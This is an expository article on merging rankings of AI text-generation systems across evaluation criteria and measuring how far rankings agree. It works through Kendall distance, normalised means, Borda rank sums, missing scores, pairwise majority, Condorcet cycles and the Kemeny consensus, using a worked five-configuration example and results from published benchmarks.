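# Combining Rankings of AI Systems Across Evaluation Criteria, and Measuring How Far Rankings Agree

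## From scores on several aspects to rankings of systems

Rank aggregation merges several orderings of the same items into one, and rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree. The French mathematicians Borda and Condorcet worked on rank aggregation in the 1780s as a question about voting. In *A new measure of rank correlation*, Kendall (1938) proposed a coefficient that is still a standard choice for measuring agreement.

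People who evaluate text-generating AI systems need both to combine rankings and to measure how far they agree. No single measure captures what makes a text good, so evaluators score each system on several qualities, such as fluency, coherence and variety of wording, and each quality gives its own ranking of the systems. The ranking also depends on the scoring method, because a formula, a language model acting as judge and a group of readers can disagree about the same texts.

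This leaves two problems. The first is to merge the orders into a single ranking that someone could act on, though some methods return only the set of systems that no other system dominates. The second is to measure how far two orders agree, such as one computed by a formula and one given by paid readers. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) faced both problems in *What are the best systems?*, a study of language benchmarks. They proposed a rule for merging rankings and tested it on simulated data, where they knew the true order. To do this, they needed to measure the distance between the true order and the one the rule produced.

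### What evaluators rank

The items in these rankings are configurations, which are also commonly called systems. A configuration is a model together with its prompt and decoding settings, ranked as a unit. The decoding settings matter because a language model yields only probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and another procedure has to turn those probabilities into text. Beam search tracks several candidate continuations and looks for a probable one. Top-*k* sampling draws at random from the *k* most probable tokens. Each procedure has its own parameters, so the number of possible configurations grows quickly. *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2024) combined six models with 59 parameter settings across five decoding strategies, which gave 354 configurations to rank.

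Simply ranking the models is unreliable because a model's position can vary widely with the way it is tested. The clearest numbers come from multiple-choice tests. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 models the same 3,679 questions under 26 set-ups that differed in prompt format, order of the answer options and the way of reading off the model's answer. Depending on the set-up, gemma4-31b scored from 31 to 89 percent. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one set-up, although two of the four did so only once each, by margins of one question and three questions.

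Some of what Parupudi varied belongs to the evaluation rather than the system being tested, and usage differs on whether "configuration" covers it. *SafetyRepro* (2026), a study of alignment benchmarks, counts the scoring method as part of the configuration, along with the prompt template, the decoding and the worked examples in the prompt. For open-ended text, it is tidier to treat the prompt and decoding as part of the system being tested and scoring as part of the measurement.

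### Aspects and instruments

An aspect, or criterion, is one quality on which an evaluator judges texts. The evaluator can be an automatic metric, an LLM judge or a person. An automatic metric computes a score with a formula or a trained scoring model. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare the outputs of other systems. In human evaluation, people rate or compare texts under written guidelines. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* that the distinction between automatic metrics and LLM judges is not sharp, since some trained metrics are themselves language models.

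*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for three automatic metrics that recur in work on open-ended generation. Diversity measures how little a text repeats itself. For runs of two, three and four words, it divides the number of distinct runs by the total number of runs, then multiplies the three fractions. In "the cat sat the cat sat", 3 of the 5 two-word runs are distinct, 3 of the 4 three-word runs, and all 3 four-word runs, so diversity is 0.6 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.45. Coherence is the average log-probability that a separate language model assigns to the generated tokens, given the prompt. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability of each token given the ones before it. Predictable text has low perplexity, which evaluators usually count as good.

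None of these metrics measures quite the quality its name suggests. In the same paper, the instructions for human raters described coherence as a consistent thread, with no jumble of topics or disconnected sentences, whereas the coherence metric measures how probable the text is under another model. The two may well be correlated, but that needs checking. Papers often omit which aspect a metric is supposed to measure. When Yang and colleagues read 50 papers closely, only 21 to 36 percent of the 183 mentions of a metric, depending on the annotator, specified the criterion it was meant to assess.

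Garces Arias and colleagues found that, among papers on text generation, the share reporting several metrics one by one rose from 83.9 to 88.0 percent between 2022 and 2024, while the share combining them in a true multicriteria comparison fell from 10.2 to 7.6 percent. Most papers therefore present several rankings and no rule for merging them. Combining automatic with human evaluation was much more common than multicriteria comparison, and grew from 39.5 to 45.2 percent of papers. Between 52 and 57 percent relied on automatic evaluation alone.

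Those counts stop just as LLM judges became common. Yang and colleagues looked at 3,334 papers from four conferences and found automatic metrics in about 95 percent throughout. The share of papers using LLM judges rose from under 1 percent before 2023 to 46 percent in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51 percent in 2020 to 43 percent in 2025. A second survey, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), covers only longer texts. Its counts by conference work out to human evaluation in about 61 percent of such papers in 2023 and 43 percent in 2025. The number of papers with human evaluation nearly doubled over those years, but work on long-form generation grew faster.

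### Why the scores do not share a scale

Diversity lies between 0 and 1. An average log-probability is zero or negative with no lower limit, and perplexity starts at 1 and has no upper limit. All three scales are at least cardinal, so the size of a difference is meaningful. Garces Arias and colleagues suggest that such metrics also justify statements like "twice as effective", which seems too generous, because a coherence of −1 is not in any obvious sense twice as good as one of −2. Their own method uses only differences between scores.

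Ratings by people are usually weaker still, because they are ordinal. On a five-point scale from "very poor" to "excellent", a 4 is better than a 3 and a 3 is better than a 2, but the two steps may not be equally large. Averaging the numbers treats the steps as equal. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that this practice, routine on leaderboards, can systematically invert the estimated effects, and that more data will not correct the error. The same objection applies when an LLM judge gives marks from 1 to 10. The choice of numbers also matters. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), twelve graduate students and several language models scored the same items on three numeric scales, and people and models agreed best on the 0-to-5 scale.

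Many human evaluations don't produce scores. Mei and colleagues went through 284 papers by hand and found yes-or-no judgments in 26 percent, comparisons of two texts in 22 percent, Likert scales (graded ratings like the five-point one above) in 22 percent and other numeric scales in 21 percent. Only 3 percent asked people to put texts in order. Researchers therefore nearly always compute a "human ranking" of systems from other kinds of judgments. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) uses the typical method. It takes 3,240 earlier human comparisons between pairs of texts from eight GPT-2 configurations and fits a statistical model of wins and losses separately for "interesting", "makes sense" and "human-like". This produces three human rankings of the eight configurations, one per aspect.

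Rankings avoid the problem of differing scales, since any measure that can order systems from better to worse can produce one. The evaluator sorts the systems by each measure, after flipping the sign of measures such as perplexity where lower is better, and from then on uses only their positions. This discards the distances between scores, so a lead of two hundredths and a lead of half the scale can both count as one place.

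### From single texts to a profile of rankings

Such a ranking is built from several layers of data, and mixing them up causes much confusion. The lowest layer consists of instance-level scores, one for each system on each text. Colombo and colleagues write *s*(*n*, *t*, *k*) for the score of system *n* on instance *k* of task *t*. Summarizing these scores over the instances, usually by taking the mean, gives the task-level score *s*(*n*, *t*), and sorting the systems by that score gives the ranking for task *t*. The same steps apply to several aspects of the same texts, with aspects in place of tasks. An evaluator who has the instance-level scores can also rank the systems on each instance first and then merge those rankings.

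Agreement on instances differs from agreement on systems. Suppose system X writes the better text on all of 100 prompts, and a judge prefers X's text on only 60 of them. The judge is wrong on 40 prompts but still puts the two systems in the right order. Consistent with this, *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that which LLM judges were best depended substantially on whether they were tested on single responses or on the order of whole systems.

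A profile is the collection of rankings, one per aspect, that an evaluator wants to combine. The term comes from voting theory, and *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats each metric as a voter, each model as a candidate, and each metric's ranking as its ballot. A merging rule is a function that takes a profile and returns one ranking.

In this invented example, five configurations, A to E, have the following scores, with ranks in brackets. Higher scores are always better. The last column gives the configurations' places in a ranking by human readers.

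| Configuration | Fluency | Coherence | Diversity | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .90 (1) | .80 (1) | .10 (5) | 5 |
| B | .88 (2) | .78 (2) | .60 (1) | 2 |
| C | .80 (3) | .60 (4) | .45 (4) | 4 |
| D | .75 (4) | .70 (3) | .50 (3) | 1 |
| E | .70 (5) | .50 (5) | .55 (2) | 3 |

The profile consists of three orders: A B C D E for fluency, A B D C E for coherence and B E D C A for diversity. The human ranking, D B E C A, is kept out of the profile so that a merged ranking can be compared with it. Garces Arias and colleagues point out that decoding tuned purely for coherence becomes repetitive, and that decoding tuned purely for diversity strays from the prompt. Configuration A, with the best fluency and coherence and a diversity of .10, would be a repetitive system.

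### Counting pairs

We compare two rankings one pair of systems at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings place the same system higher, and discordant if they place different systems higher. If either ranking gives the two systems the same place, the pair is tied in that ranking and is neither concordant nor discordant.

Three systems are enough to see it. Let one ranking be X Y Z and the other Y Z X. There are three pairs. Both rankings have Y ahead of Z, so that pair is concordant. The first has X ahead of Y and X ahead of Z, the second has both the other way round, and so these two pairs are discordant. The number of discordant pairs is the Kendall distance, here 2. It also equals the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other: X changes places with Y, then with Z. For *n* systems without ties the distance runs from 0, for identical orders,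 to *n*(*n* − 1)/2, for reversed ones, which makes 3 the maximum for three systems and 10 for five. (The formula that Colombo and colleagues print sums over *i* and *j* in both orders and so counts every pair twice. That doubles the distance but does not affect which of two rankings is closer to a third.)

Comparing rankings requires a rule for ties. *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties*, written with database searches in mind, notes that sorting by a field with few distinct values produces many ties. A five-point rating is such a field. One option is to break ties by a fixed rule before comparing the rankings, as Gordienko and colleagues do when they need strict orders. Another is to count only discordant pairs, so that ties add nothing to the distance, but then two different rankings can be at distance 0. For example, the ranking X Y Z has no discordant pairs with a ranking that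 ties X and Y ahead of Z. *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) describes the usual fix, which adds a penalty *p* for each pair tied in one ranking but not the other, and nothing for a pair tied in both.

The penalty *p* must be at least one half. Going from "X ahead of Y" to a tie is a distance of *p*, and going from the tie to "Y ahead of X" is another *p*, while going directly between the two strict orders is a distance of 1. If *p* were below one half, going through the tie would be shorter than going directly, which no proper distance allows. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) gives the permitted range as 0.5 to 1 and uses 0.5.

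The five configurations have no ties within any aspect, so the distance between two rankings is simply the number of pairs they order differently. Fluency and coherence differ only on the pair C and D, a distance of 1 out of 10. Diversity is at distance 7 from fluency and 6 from coherence. Kendall's tau, which rescales the same count to run from −1 for reversed orders to +1 for identical ones, would be negative for both. Moving A from first place to last accounts for most of each distance, because it makes four pairs discordant regardless of how the other four configurations are ordered.

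## Averaging scores and adding up ranks

The simplest way to merge several aspects is to average each system's scores and sort the systems by the average. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, call this the default choice of practitioners. For system *n* over *T* aspects, the mean of the scores *s*(*n*, *t*) is

*m*(*n*) = [*s*(*n*, 1) + *s*(*n*, 2) + … + *s*(*n*, *T*)] / *T*

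Configuration A's average score is (.90 + .80 + .10)/3 = .600. B averages .753, C .617, D .650 and E .583, so the order from best to worst is B, D, C, A, E. A leads D by .15 on fluency and .10 on coherence but trails it by .40 on diversity, so D has the higher average.

Averaging the scores treats a hundredth of diversity as worth as much as a hundredth of fluency, which nothing in the metrics supports. An evaluator who reported diversity as a percentage, 10 for A and 60 for B, would get the order B E D C A, which is the diversity ranking, because the other two scores would be too small to affect the order. The mean also lets any strength make up for any weakness at a fixed rate, and an evaluator may not want high fluency to make up for repetitive text.

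Colombo and colleagues give an example with three systems, here called X, Y and Z, and six tasks, where lower scores are better. The systems' scores add up to 16.72, 19.61 and 20.23, so the mean ranks X first and Z last. But the third task has scores of 10, 13 and 15, while four of the others have scores of 2.2 or less. Without the third task, the totals are 6.72, 6.61 and 5.23, and the order reverses. Z is the best system on half of the tasks.

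Even when scores are on a common scale, readers tend to infer too much from a higher mean. Oh (2026), in *Position*, took the top 20 models (or all of them, where there were fewer) on each of ten public leaderboards and compared them in pairs. For each pair, Oh checked whether the model with the better mean won on more than 60 percent of the tasks, whether its lead was more than negligible relative to the variation between tasks, and whether the order would stay the same if a fifth of the tasks were removed. In more than half of the comparisons, at least one check failed. The model with the better mean may still have won most of the tasks in these comparisons, since winning 58 percent of them fails the first check. On one leaderboard covering 57 school and professional subjects, failures were most common among the top ten models, whose order attracts the most attention.

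### Normalising the scores

The usual remedy for differing scales is to normalise each aspect before averaging. Min-max normalisation subtracts the lowest score on the aspect and divides by the range:

*u*(*n*, *t*) = [*s*(*n*, *t*) − min(*t*)] / [max(*t*) − min(*t*)]

The best system on each aspect then gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A z-score instead subtracts the mean of all the systems' scores on that aspect and divides by their standard deviation, so it measures how many standard deviations a system is above or below the average. With either method, the evaluator then averages over aspects as before.

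In the example, fluency ranges from .70 to .90, coherence from .50 to .80 and diversity from .10 to .60. After min-max normalisation, D's scores are .25, .67 and .80, with a mean of .572. A's are 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of .667. A moves from fourth place to second, making the order B A D C E. Z-scores give the same order.

System A rose because normalisation changed the weights. Dividing by the ranges .20, .30 and .50 is the same as multiplying fluency by 5, coherence by 3.33 and diversity by 2. Their shares of the total weight are then about 48, 32 and 19 percent, compared with a third each in the raw mean. Min-max normalisation gives the gap between the worst and best systems equal weight on every aspect, which is hard to defend when the systems barely differ on one of them. If all five had fluency between .88 and .90, readers might not notice any difference, but the most fluent would still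 get 1 and the least fluent 0.

The range also depends on which systems take part. Suppose a sixth configuration produces near-gibberish and comes last on every criterion, with fluency .10, coherence .10 and diversity .05. Adding it widens the fluency range from .20 to .80 but the diversity range only from .50 to .55, so a given difference in fluency now counts for much less. The normalised means become .982 for B, .829 for D, .772 for C, .744 for E and .697 for A, which moves A from second place to fifth. Z-scores would have the same effect.

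A range fixed in advance avoids this. The raw mean in the example uses one, since it treats 0 and 1 as the ends of every scale. A metric with no upper or lower limit has no natural ends to use, which is one of Colombo and colleagues' objections to normalising. They also object that normalising does not capture how hard each task is. For example, a rise from .95 to .97 may be harder to achieve than a rise from .50 to .60.

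### Choosing weights

Since every average has weights, an evaluator may as well choose them openly. The weighted mean is

*m*(*n*) = *w*(1)*s*(*n*, 1) + *w*(2)*s*(*n*, 2) + … + *w*(*T*)*s*(*n*, *T*)

with weights that add up to 1. Working out where the order changes is often more informative than the order itself. A leads B by .02 on both fluency and coherence and trails by .50 on diversity, so on raw scores A comes out ahead only if diversity has a weight below about 3.8 percent. Hardly anyone who included diversity at all would give it so little, and the choice between A and B is therefore not sensitive to the weights. A and D are closer. If fluency and coherence share the remaining weight equally, A passes D once the weight of diversity falls below about 24 percent.

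Equal weights need a justification too. Fluency and coherence order the five configurations almost identically, so if they partly measure one quality, that quality gets two-thirds of the total weight. Real benchmarks have the same problem. HELM, a framework for testing language models on many metrics, records several versions of accuracy that differ in how strictly an answer must match. Four of the six HELM metrics in Gordienko and colleagues' main analysis were versions of accuracy, so an equal average of the six would mostly measure accuracy.

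One defensible way to set weights is to base them on how people will use the systems. *Capability Indexes Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests language models, describes separate indexes for professions such as law and finance. The company weights each capability by how often real tasks in the field require it, using a taxonomy of work activities. In the finance index, multi-step office work gets 30 percent of the weight and business knowledge gets 25 percent. These weights are still judgments, since a rare task may matter more than a common one, but readers can dispute them.

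### Rank sums and mean win rates

The rank sum, or Borda count, adds up each system's ranks over the aspects and puts the lowest sum first. With *r*(*n*, *t*) for the rank of system *n* on aspect *t*, the rank sum is

*R*(*n*) = *r*(*n*, 1) + *r*(*n*, 2) + … + *r*(*n*, *T*)

A's ranks of 1, 1 and 5 add up to 7, and B's ranks of 2, 2 and 1 add up to 5. The totals for C, D and E are 11, 10 and 12. The order is B, A, D, C, E, the same as after normalisation.

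Mean win rate is the share of the other systems that a given system beats on each aspect, averaged over the aspects. System A beats all four others on fluency and coherence and none on diversity, so its mean win rate is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = .667.

The two rules must agree when there are no ties. A system ranked *r* among *N* systems beats the *N* − *r* systems below it, so its win rate on that aspect is (*N* − *r*)/(*N* − 1). Averaging over *T* aspects gives

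*W*(*n*) = [*N* − *R*(*n*)/*T*] / (*N* − 1)

Only *R*(*n*) differs between systems, and *W* falls as *R* rises, so the system with the lowest rank sum always has the highest win rate. For A, the formula gives (5 − 7/3)/4 = .667 again. The equation still holds with ties if tied systems share the average of their places and a tie counts as half a win. If a tie counts as no win for either system, ranking by rank sum and ranking by win rate can give different orders.

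| Configuration | Raw mean | Min-max mean | Z-score mean | Rank sum | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .600 (4) | .667 (2) | 0.14 (2) | 7 (2) | .667 (2) |
| B | .753 (1) | .944 (1) | 0.93 (1) | 5 (1) | .833 (1) |
| C | .617 (3) | .511 (4) | −0.23 (4) | 11 (4) | .333 (4) |
| D | .650 (2) | .572 (3) | −0.06 (3) | 10 (3) | .417 (3) |
| E | .583 (5) | .300 (5) | −0.78 (5) | 12 (5) | .250 (5) |

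Reporting diversity as a percentage does not change the rank sum, because ranks do not depend on units. The gibberish configuration ranks last on every criterion, so it does not affect the other ranks either. Colombo and colleagues adopted the rank sum also because it is a quick approximation to the Kemeny consensus, which is slow to compute exactly.

However, adding up ranks discards the distances between scores. If A's diversity were .44 instead of .10, A would be a much better system but still last on diversity, just behind C. Its rank sum would stay at 7, while its raw mean would rise from .600 to .713, making it second by that measure.

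Evaluators can also weight ranks. Gordienko and colleagues note that repeating an aspect's ranking two or three times is the same as giving it a weight of two or three. But the same weight has a different effect on ranks than on scores. A overtakes B in the weighted rank sum once diversity's weight falls below 20 percent, compared with 3.8 percent on the raw scores, because ranking turns A's narrow leads on the other two aspects into full places.

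### When another system joins

The most serious weakness of rank sums appears when the list of systems changes. Take A and B alone. A is first on fluency and coherence and second on diversity, for a sum of 4, and B has 5, so A leads. Now add the others one at a time:

| Systems ranked | A's ranks | A's sum | B's ranks | B's sum | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | A |
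| A, B, C | 1, 1, 3 | 5 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | tie |
| A, B, C, D | 1, 1, 4 | 6 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | B |
| All five | 1, 1, 5 | 7 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | B |

No score of A or B changed, and no aspect changed its order of the two. C, D and E all fall below both A and B on fluency and coherence, where they cost neither of them anything. On diversity they land between B and A, and each of them pushes A down one more place. The raw mean cannot behave like this, because the means of A and B do not depend on anyone else's scores. (Voting theorists call the missing property independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem.)

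The new result has some merit, because A's leads over B are tiny and its deficit is huge, and the three systems in between roughly reflect that difference. With all five systems, B is ahead on both the rank sum and the raw mean. But the number of systems in a gap depends on which systems are included. If someone adds two variants of A, each slightly worse than A on every aspect but still ahead of B on fluency and coherence, B drops to fourth on both. Its rank sum rises to 9 while A's stays at 7, so A is in front again. Such near-copies are common when the items are decoding configurations, since evaluators often test a grid of neighbouring settings of one model.

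Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect in real benchmark data. They used HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, to rank models on accuracy, running time and output length (lower is better for the last two). For each subject, they took the 15 most accurate models with complete data and averaged each model's three ranks, then added one more model and repeated the calculation.

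In high school world history, the added model was Llama-2. It was less accurate than all 15 original models and finished last overall, but it was faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Before it was added, the top five were two versions of GPT-4, then Claude-3-Opus, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Afterwards, Claude-3-Opus was fifth, and Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 had each moved up one place. Adding one model changed the order of at least one pair among the original 15 in 44 of the 57 subjects.

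Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so a threshold of one changed pair per subject is easy to meet, and the count of 44 does not measure how often the top places change. The three metrics also conflict more than most measures of text quality would, because accurate models tend to be slower. Adding one system can lower another by at most one place per metric, so only pairs that were already close can switch, though many pairs near the top of a leaderboard are close.

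### One level or two

Colombo and colleagues propose two ways to apply the rank sum when an evaluator ranks the systems on each text instead of averaging the scores first.

Their two-level procedure ranks the systems on each text, one aspect at a time. It adds up each system's ranks over all the texts to get one ranking per aspect, then adds up the ranks in those rankings to get the final order. The one-level procedure adds up each system's ranks over all texts and aspects together.

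The one-level and two-level procedures can disagree even with two systems. Suppose X and Y each write ten texts, and X has the better text in six of ten comparisons on fluency, six on coherence and one on diversity. The two-level procedure puts X ahead on two aspects and Y on one, so it ranks X first. The one-level procedure ranks Y first, because Y wins 17 of the 30 comparisons and X wins 13. The results differ because the two-level procedure first ranks the systems on each aspect, which makes a 6–4 win count the same as a 9–1 win.

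The one-level procedure keeps those margins but gives more weight to aspects or tasks with more texts. If one task has 1,000 texts and another has 100, the larger one adds ten times as many rankings to the pool, usually just because its data were cheap to collect. This problem goes away when every aspect covers the same texts, and the one-level procedure then seems the better choice for an evaluator who cares how often a system wins. The two-level procedure suits an evaluator who wants each aspect to count equally, however lopsided its results.

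In practice, adding up ranks in one step or in two usually gives fairly similar orders. Himmi and colleagues compared the two methods on real data for summarisation, translation, dialogue and other tasks, with some of the scores removed. Kendall's tau between the two orders averaged 0.80, and they had the same system in first place 67 percent of the time. Both agreed much less with the order from averaging scores, with a tau of about 0.2 and the same winner in roughly one case in five.

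### When scores are missing

The methods above assume a table with no missing scores. Often a system has no score on some aspect or task, perhaps because the test is expensive to run or the data are private. Evaluators commonly drop the task, drop the system, or average whatever scores exist. Averaging the available scores can badly distort the ranking, as Himmi and colleagues show with ten models on four tasks from a multilingual benchmark, after deleting 18 of the 40 scores. M0 had the best remaining score on all three tasks where it still had one. M7 had a single score left, on a sentence-retrieval task where every model did well. Averaging put M7 first and M0 third, although M0 had beaten M7 on the only task they shared.

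Their own method works with ranks. It averages each system's rank over every complete ranking compatible with the known order, giving each ranking equal weight, and uses these averages in the rank sum. If A's diversity score were missing, the known order would be B E D C, and A could go in any of five positions. B is second in one of the five rankings and first in the other four, so its average rank is 1.2. E averages 2.4, D 3.6 and C 4.8, and A averages 3, the middle place.

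As more systems lack scores, listing all the compatible rankings soon becomes impossible. Himmi and colleagues instead compute, for each pair of systems *i* and *j*, the proportion of compatible rankings that put *i* ahead of *j*. The proportion is 1 or 0 if both systems have scores and one half if neither does. The paper prints the 1 and the 0 the wrong way round, which contradicts its own definition. If only *j* has a score, and ranks *r*th among *k* scored systems, the proportion is *r*/(*k* + 1). Adding up these proportions gives a simple rule for *N* systems. A system without a score gets the middle rank, (*N* + 1)/2, and a system in place *r* among the *k* scored ones gets *r*(*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1), which spreads the scored systems evenly across the scale.

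In the example, A's rank sum would then be 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 and B's 2 + 2 + 1.2 = 5.2. A would come first because its worst aspect was not measured. Himmi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, giving the case of a system that is poor only on the task where its score is missing. Averaging the available scores has the same fault here, with .85 for A and .753 for B. Assigning the middle place also favors a system about which nothing is known. In the multilingual example, a model with no scores came sixth, ahead of one whose only known result was fifth out of seven.

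To test the method, Himmi and colleagues deleted scores at random from several benchmarks and compared the resulting order with the one from the full data. The rank-based method kept a higher tau than averaging the available scores, by more than 0.10 in the tests with one score per task. This is good evidence that the method copes with scores lost by accident, but weaker evidence for cases where a developer decides which results to publish, since weak results are the most likely to be left out. Himmi and colleagues also suggest an interval around each pairwise proportion, which is narrower when there are more comparisons, and treat a pair as undecided if the interval includes one half.

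### Rules that leaderboards use

Current leaderboards use both families of rules. Gordienko and colleagues cite HELM's original 2023 paper as an example of mean win rate. In December 2025 Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, announced a newer HELM leaderboard that compares models by their mean score on seven Arabic-language tests. The best model with open weights averaged .786. HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to its project page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

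Gordienko and colleagues report that MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into numerical vectors, uses the Borda count. Its multilingual extension, *MMTEB*, has more than 500 tasks in 10 categories and over 250 languages. With tasks this varied, it would be hard to argue that a hundredth of a point means the same on all of them. The Borda count doesn't need that assumption because it uses only ranks. Hakari Bench, a leaderboard for search and retrieval, also sorts by Borda score by default, but readers can switch to either of two kinds of mean and easily see whether the choice of rule matters.

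The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of language models, is a weighted mean of scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, from November 2026, which combines nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category has 25 percent of the weight, and individual tests have between 5 and 15 percent. Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of language models, reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories, which gave it an overall score of 26.0.

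One of the nine tests produces an Elo rating, a number from chess that reflects wins and losses against other players, which here come from judges comparing pairs of submissions. A model's rating can shift whenever a new model joins, which would make the index unstable in the same way as rank sums. To prevent this, Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating for the index on the day the model enters and converts it with a fixed formula, (Elo − 500)/2000, cut off at 0 and 1. A rating of 1000 becomes .25 regardless of which other models are on the list. Because the ratings are frozen, the index can drift away from the current ratings, and Raschka notes that the average of the four published categories may not match the official total for this reason.

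The index's weights changed twice in 2026. In January it had four categories at 25 percent each. In June the company raised agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a job in many steps, to 34 percent and cut the general category to 18. In October it weighted the categories equally again but added several new tests. A model's rank could therefore change twice that year even if the model stayed the same, so totals are comparable only within one version of the index.

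## Pairwise majority, the Kemeny consensus and Arrow's theorem

With rank sums, the order of two systems depends on which other systems are in the table. Pairwise majority avoids this by comparing systems two at a time. It puts X above Y when X outranks Y on more aspects than Y outranks X.

The five configurations in the running example give ten pairwise comparisons. Each cell shows the number of aspects on which the row's configuration is ahead of the column's, then the number on which it is behind.

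| | A | B | C | D | E | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 2–1 | 2–1 | 2–1 | 2–1 | +4 |
| B | 1–2 | | 3–0 | 3–0 | 3–0 | +2 |
| C | 1–2 | 0–3 | | 1–2 | 2–1 | −2 |
| D | 1–2 | 0–3 | 2–1 | | 2–1 | 0 |
| E | 1–2 | 0–3 | 1–2 | 1–2 | | −4 |

A beats every other configuration, which makes it the Condorcet winner. B beats the remaining three, D beats C and E, and C beats E, so the majority order is A, B, D, C, E. The last column gives each configuration's pairwise wins minus its pairwise losses, the score that Copeland's rule uses to rank systems. Copeland's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, and it still produces an order when there is none, though often with ties.

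The rank sum put B first. In *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, a paper on merging the results of several search engines, Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001) point out that no rule with fixed points for each place, including the rank sum, can guarantee first place to a Condorcet winner.

It is debatable whether A deserves first place. Pairwise majority counts each aspect equally regardless of margin, so A's two narrow wins over B outweigh its one heavy loss. Human readers put A last. However, adding another system, even a near-copy of an existing one, cannot change the majority result between A and B, whereas it could change their order under the rank sum.

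An even number of aspects can produce ties, which cause a separate problem. In the six-task example from Colombo and colleagues, where the mean ranked X first and Z last, Z beats Y on four tasks and Y beats X on four. One would expect Z to beat X, but they tie at three tasks each.

### Condorcet cycles

Majority results can also contradict each other. Gordienko and colleagues found such a contradiction in HELM's results for Formal Logic, an MMLU subject, with shorter times and outputs again counted as better.

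| Place | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (1.00) |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (1.17) |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. These majority results form a Condorcet cycle, so no ranking of the models agrees with all of them. Each model is first on one metric, second on another and third on the other, so every rank sum is 6. Each also wins one pairwise comparison and loses one, so every Copeland score is 0. No rule that treats the metrics alike and the models alike can rank one model above another.

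Dropping length doesn't produce an order either. An evaluator might drop it as unimportant, since the answer to a multiple-choice question is one letter and the lengths vary by only one byte. Qwen1.5 would then beat GPT-3.5 on both remaining metrics, and GPT-4 would tie with both models.

Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, and describe them as widespread once accuracy and efficiency metrics are combined. However, they counted a subject if they found even one cycle in a large search. They tried all 20 sets of three metrics out of six, and checked about 1,500 trios of models, every trio that could be formed from the more than 20 models. Three random rankings of three models form a cycle one time in 18, so a search this large would find cycles in almost any data without strong structure. The 51 subjects show that cycles occur in real results, but an evaluator with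 one fixed set of metrics and a handful of models will find them far less often.

### The Kemeny consensus

The Kemeny consensus is the ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance to the rankings in the profile. Write *σ*(*t*) for the ranking on aspect *t* and *d* for the Kendall distance. The cost of a candidate ranking *σ* is

*K*(*σ*) = *d*(*σ*, *σ*(1)) + *d*(*σ*, *σ*(2)) + … + *d*(*σ*, *σ*(*T*))

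and the consensus is the *σ* with the lowest cost. The distance counts pairs, so the cost splits into pairs too. Putting X above Y costs one point for each aspect that has them the other way round.

In the example, all three aspects rank B above C, D and E. They split two to one on each of the other seven pairs, so any ranking disagrees with at least one aspect on each of those pairs, and its total distance to the three aspects is at least 7. The majority order, A B D C E, achieves this minimum, with a distance of 1 to fluency, 0 to coherence and 6 to diversity. The rank-sum order, B A D C E, differs from it only in placing B above A, which disagrees with two aspects instead of one and raises the total to 8. The order by raw means, B D C A E, has a total of 10.

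In general, if the majority results form a complete order without cycles, that order has the fewest possible disagreements with the input rankings on every pair, so it must be the Kemeny consensus. If the results form a cycle, the Kemeny consensus overrules some of them while keeping the total number of disagreements as small as possible. For a cycle of three systems, this means overruling the narrowest majority. On Formal Logic all three majorities are equally narrow. The three orders that follow the cycle from different starting points each have 4 disagreements with the metrics' rankings, and the other three orders each have 5. There are therefore three consensus rankings, identical to the three metrics' own rankings, so the method doesn't help the evaluator choose among them.

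Ties cause less trouble. In Colombo and colleagues' six-task example, the order Z Y X costs 7 and is the only consensus.

Colombo and colleagues prefer the Kemeny consensus partly because Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that it is the only rule that treats all systems alike, puts a Condorcet winner first, and is consistent. Consistency means roughly that if two sets of aspects separately lead to the same consensus, the two sets together also lead to it.

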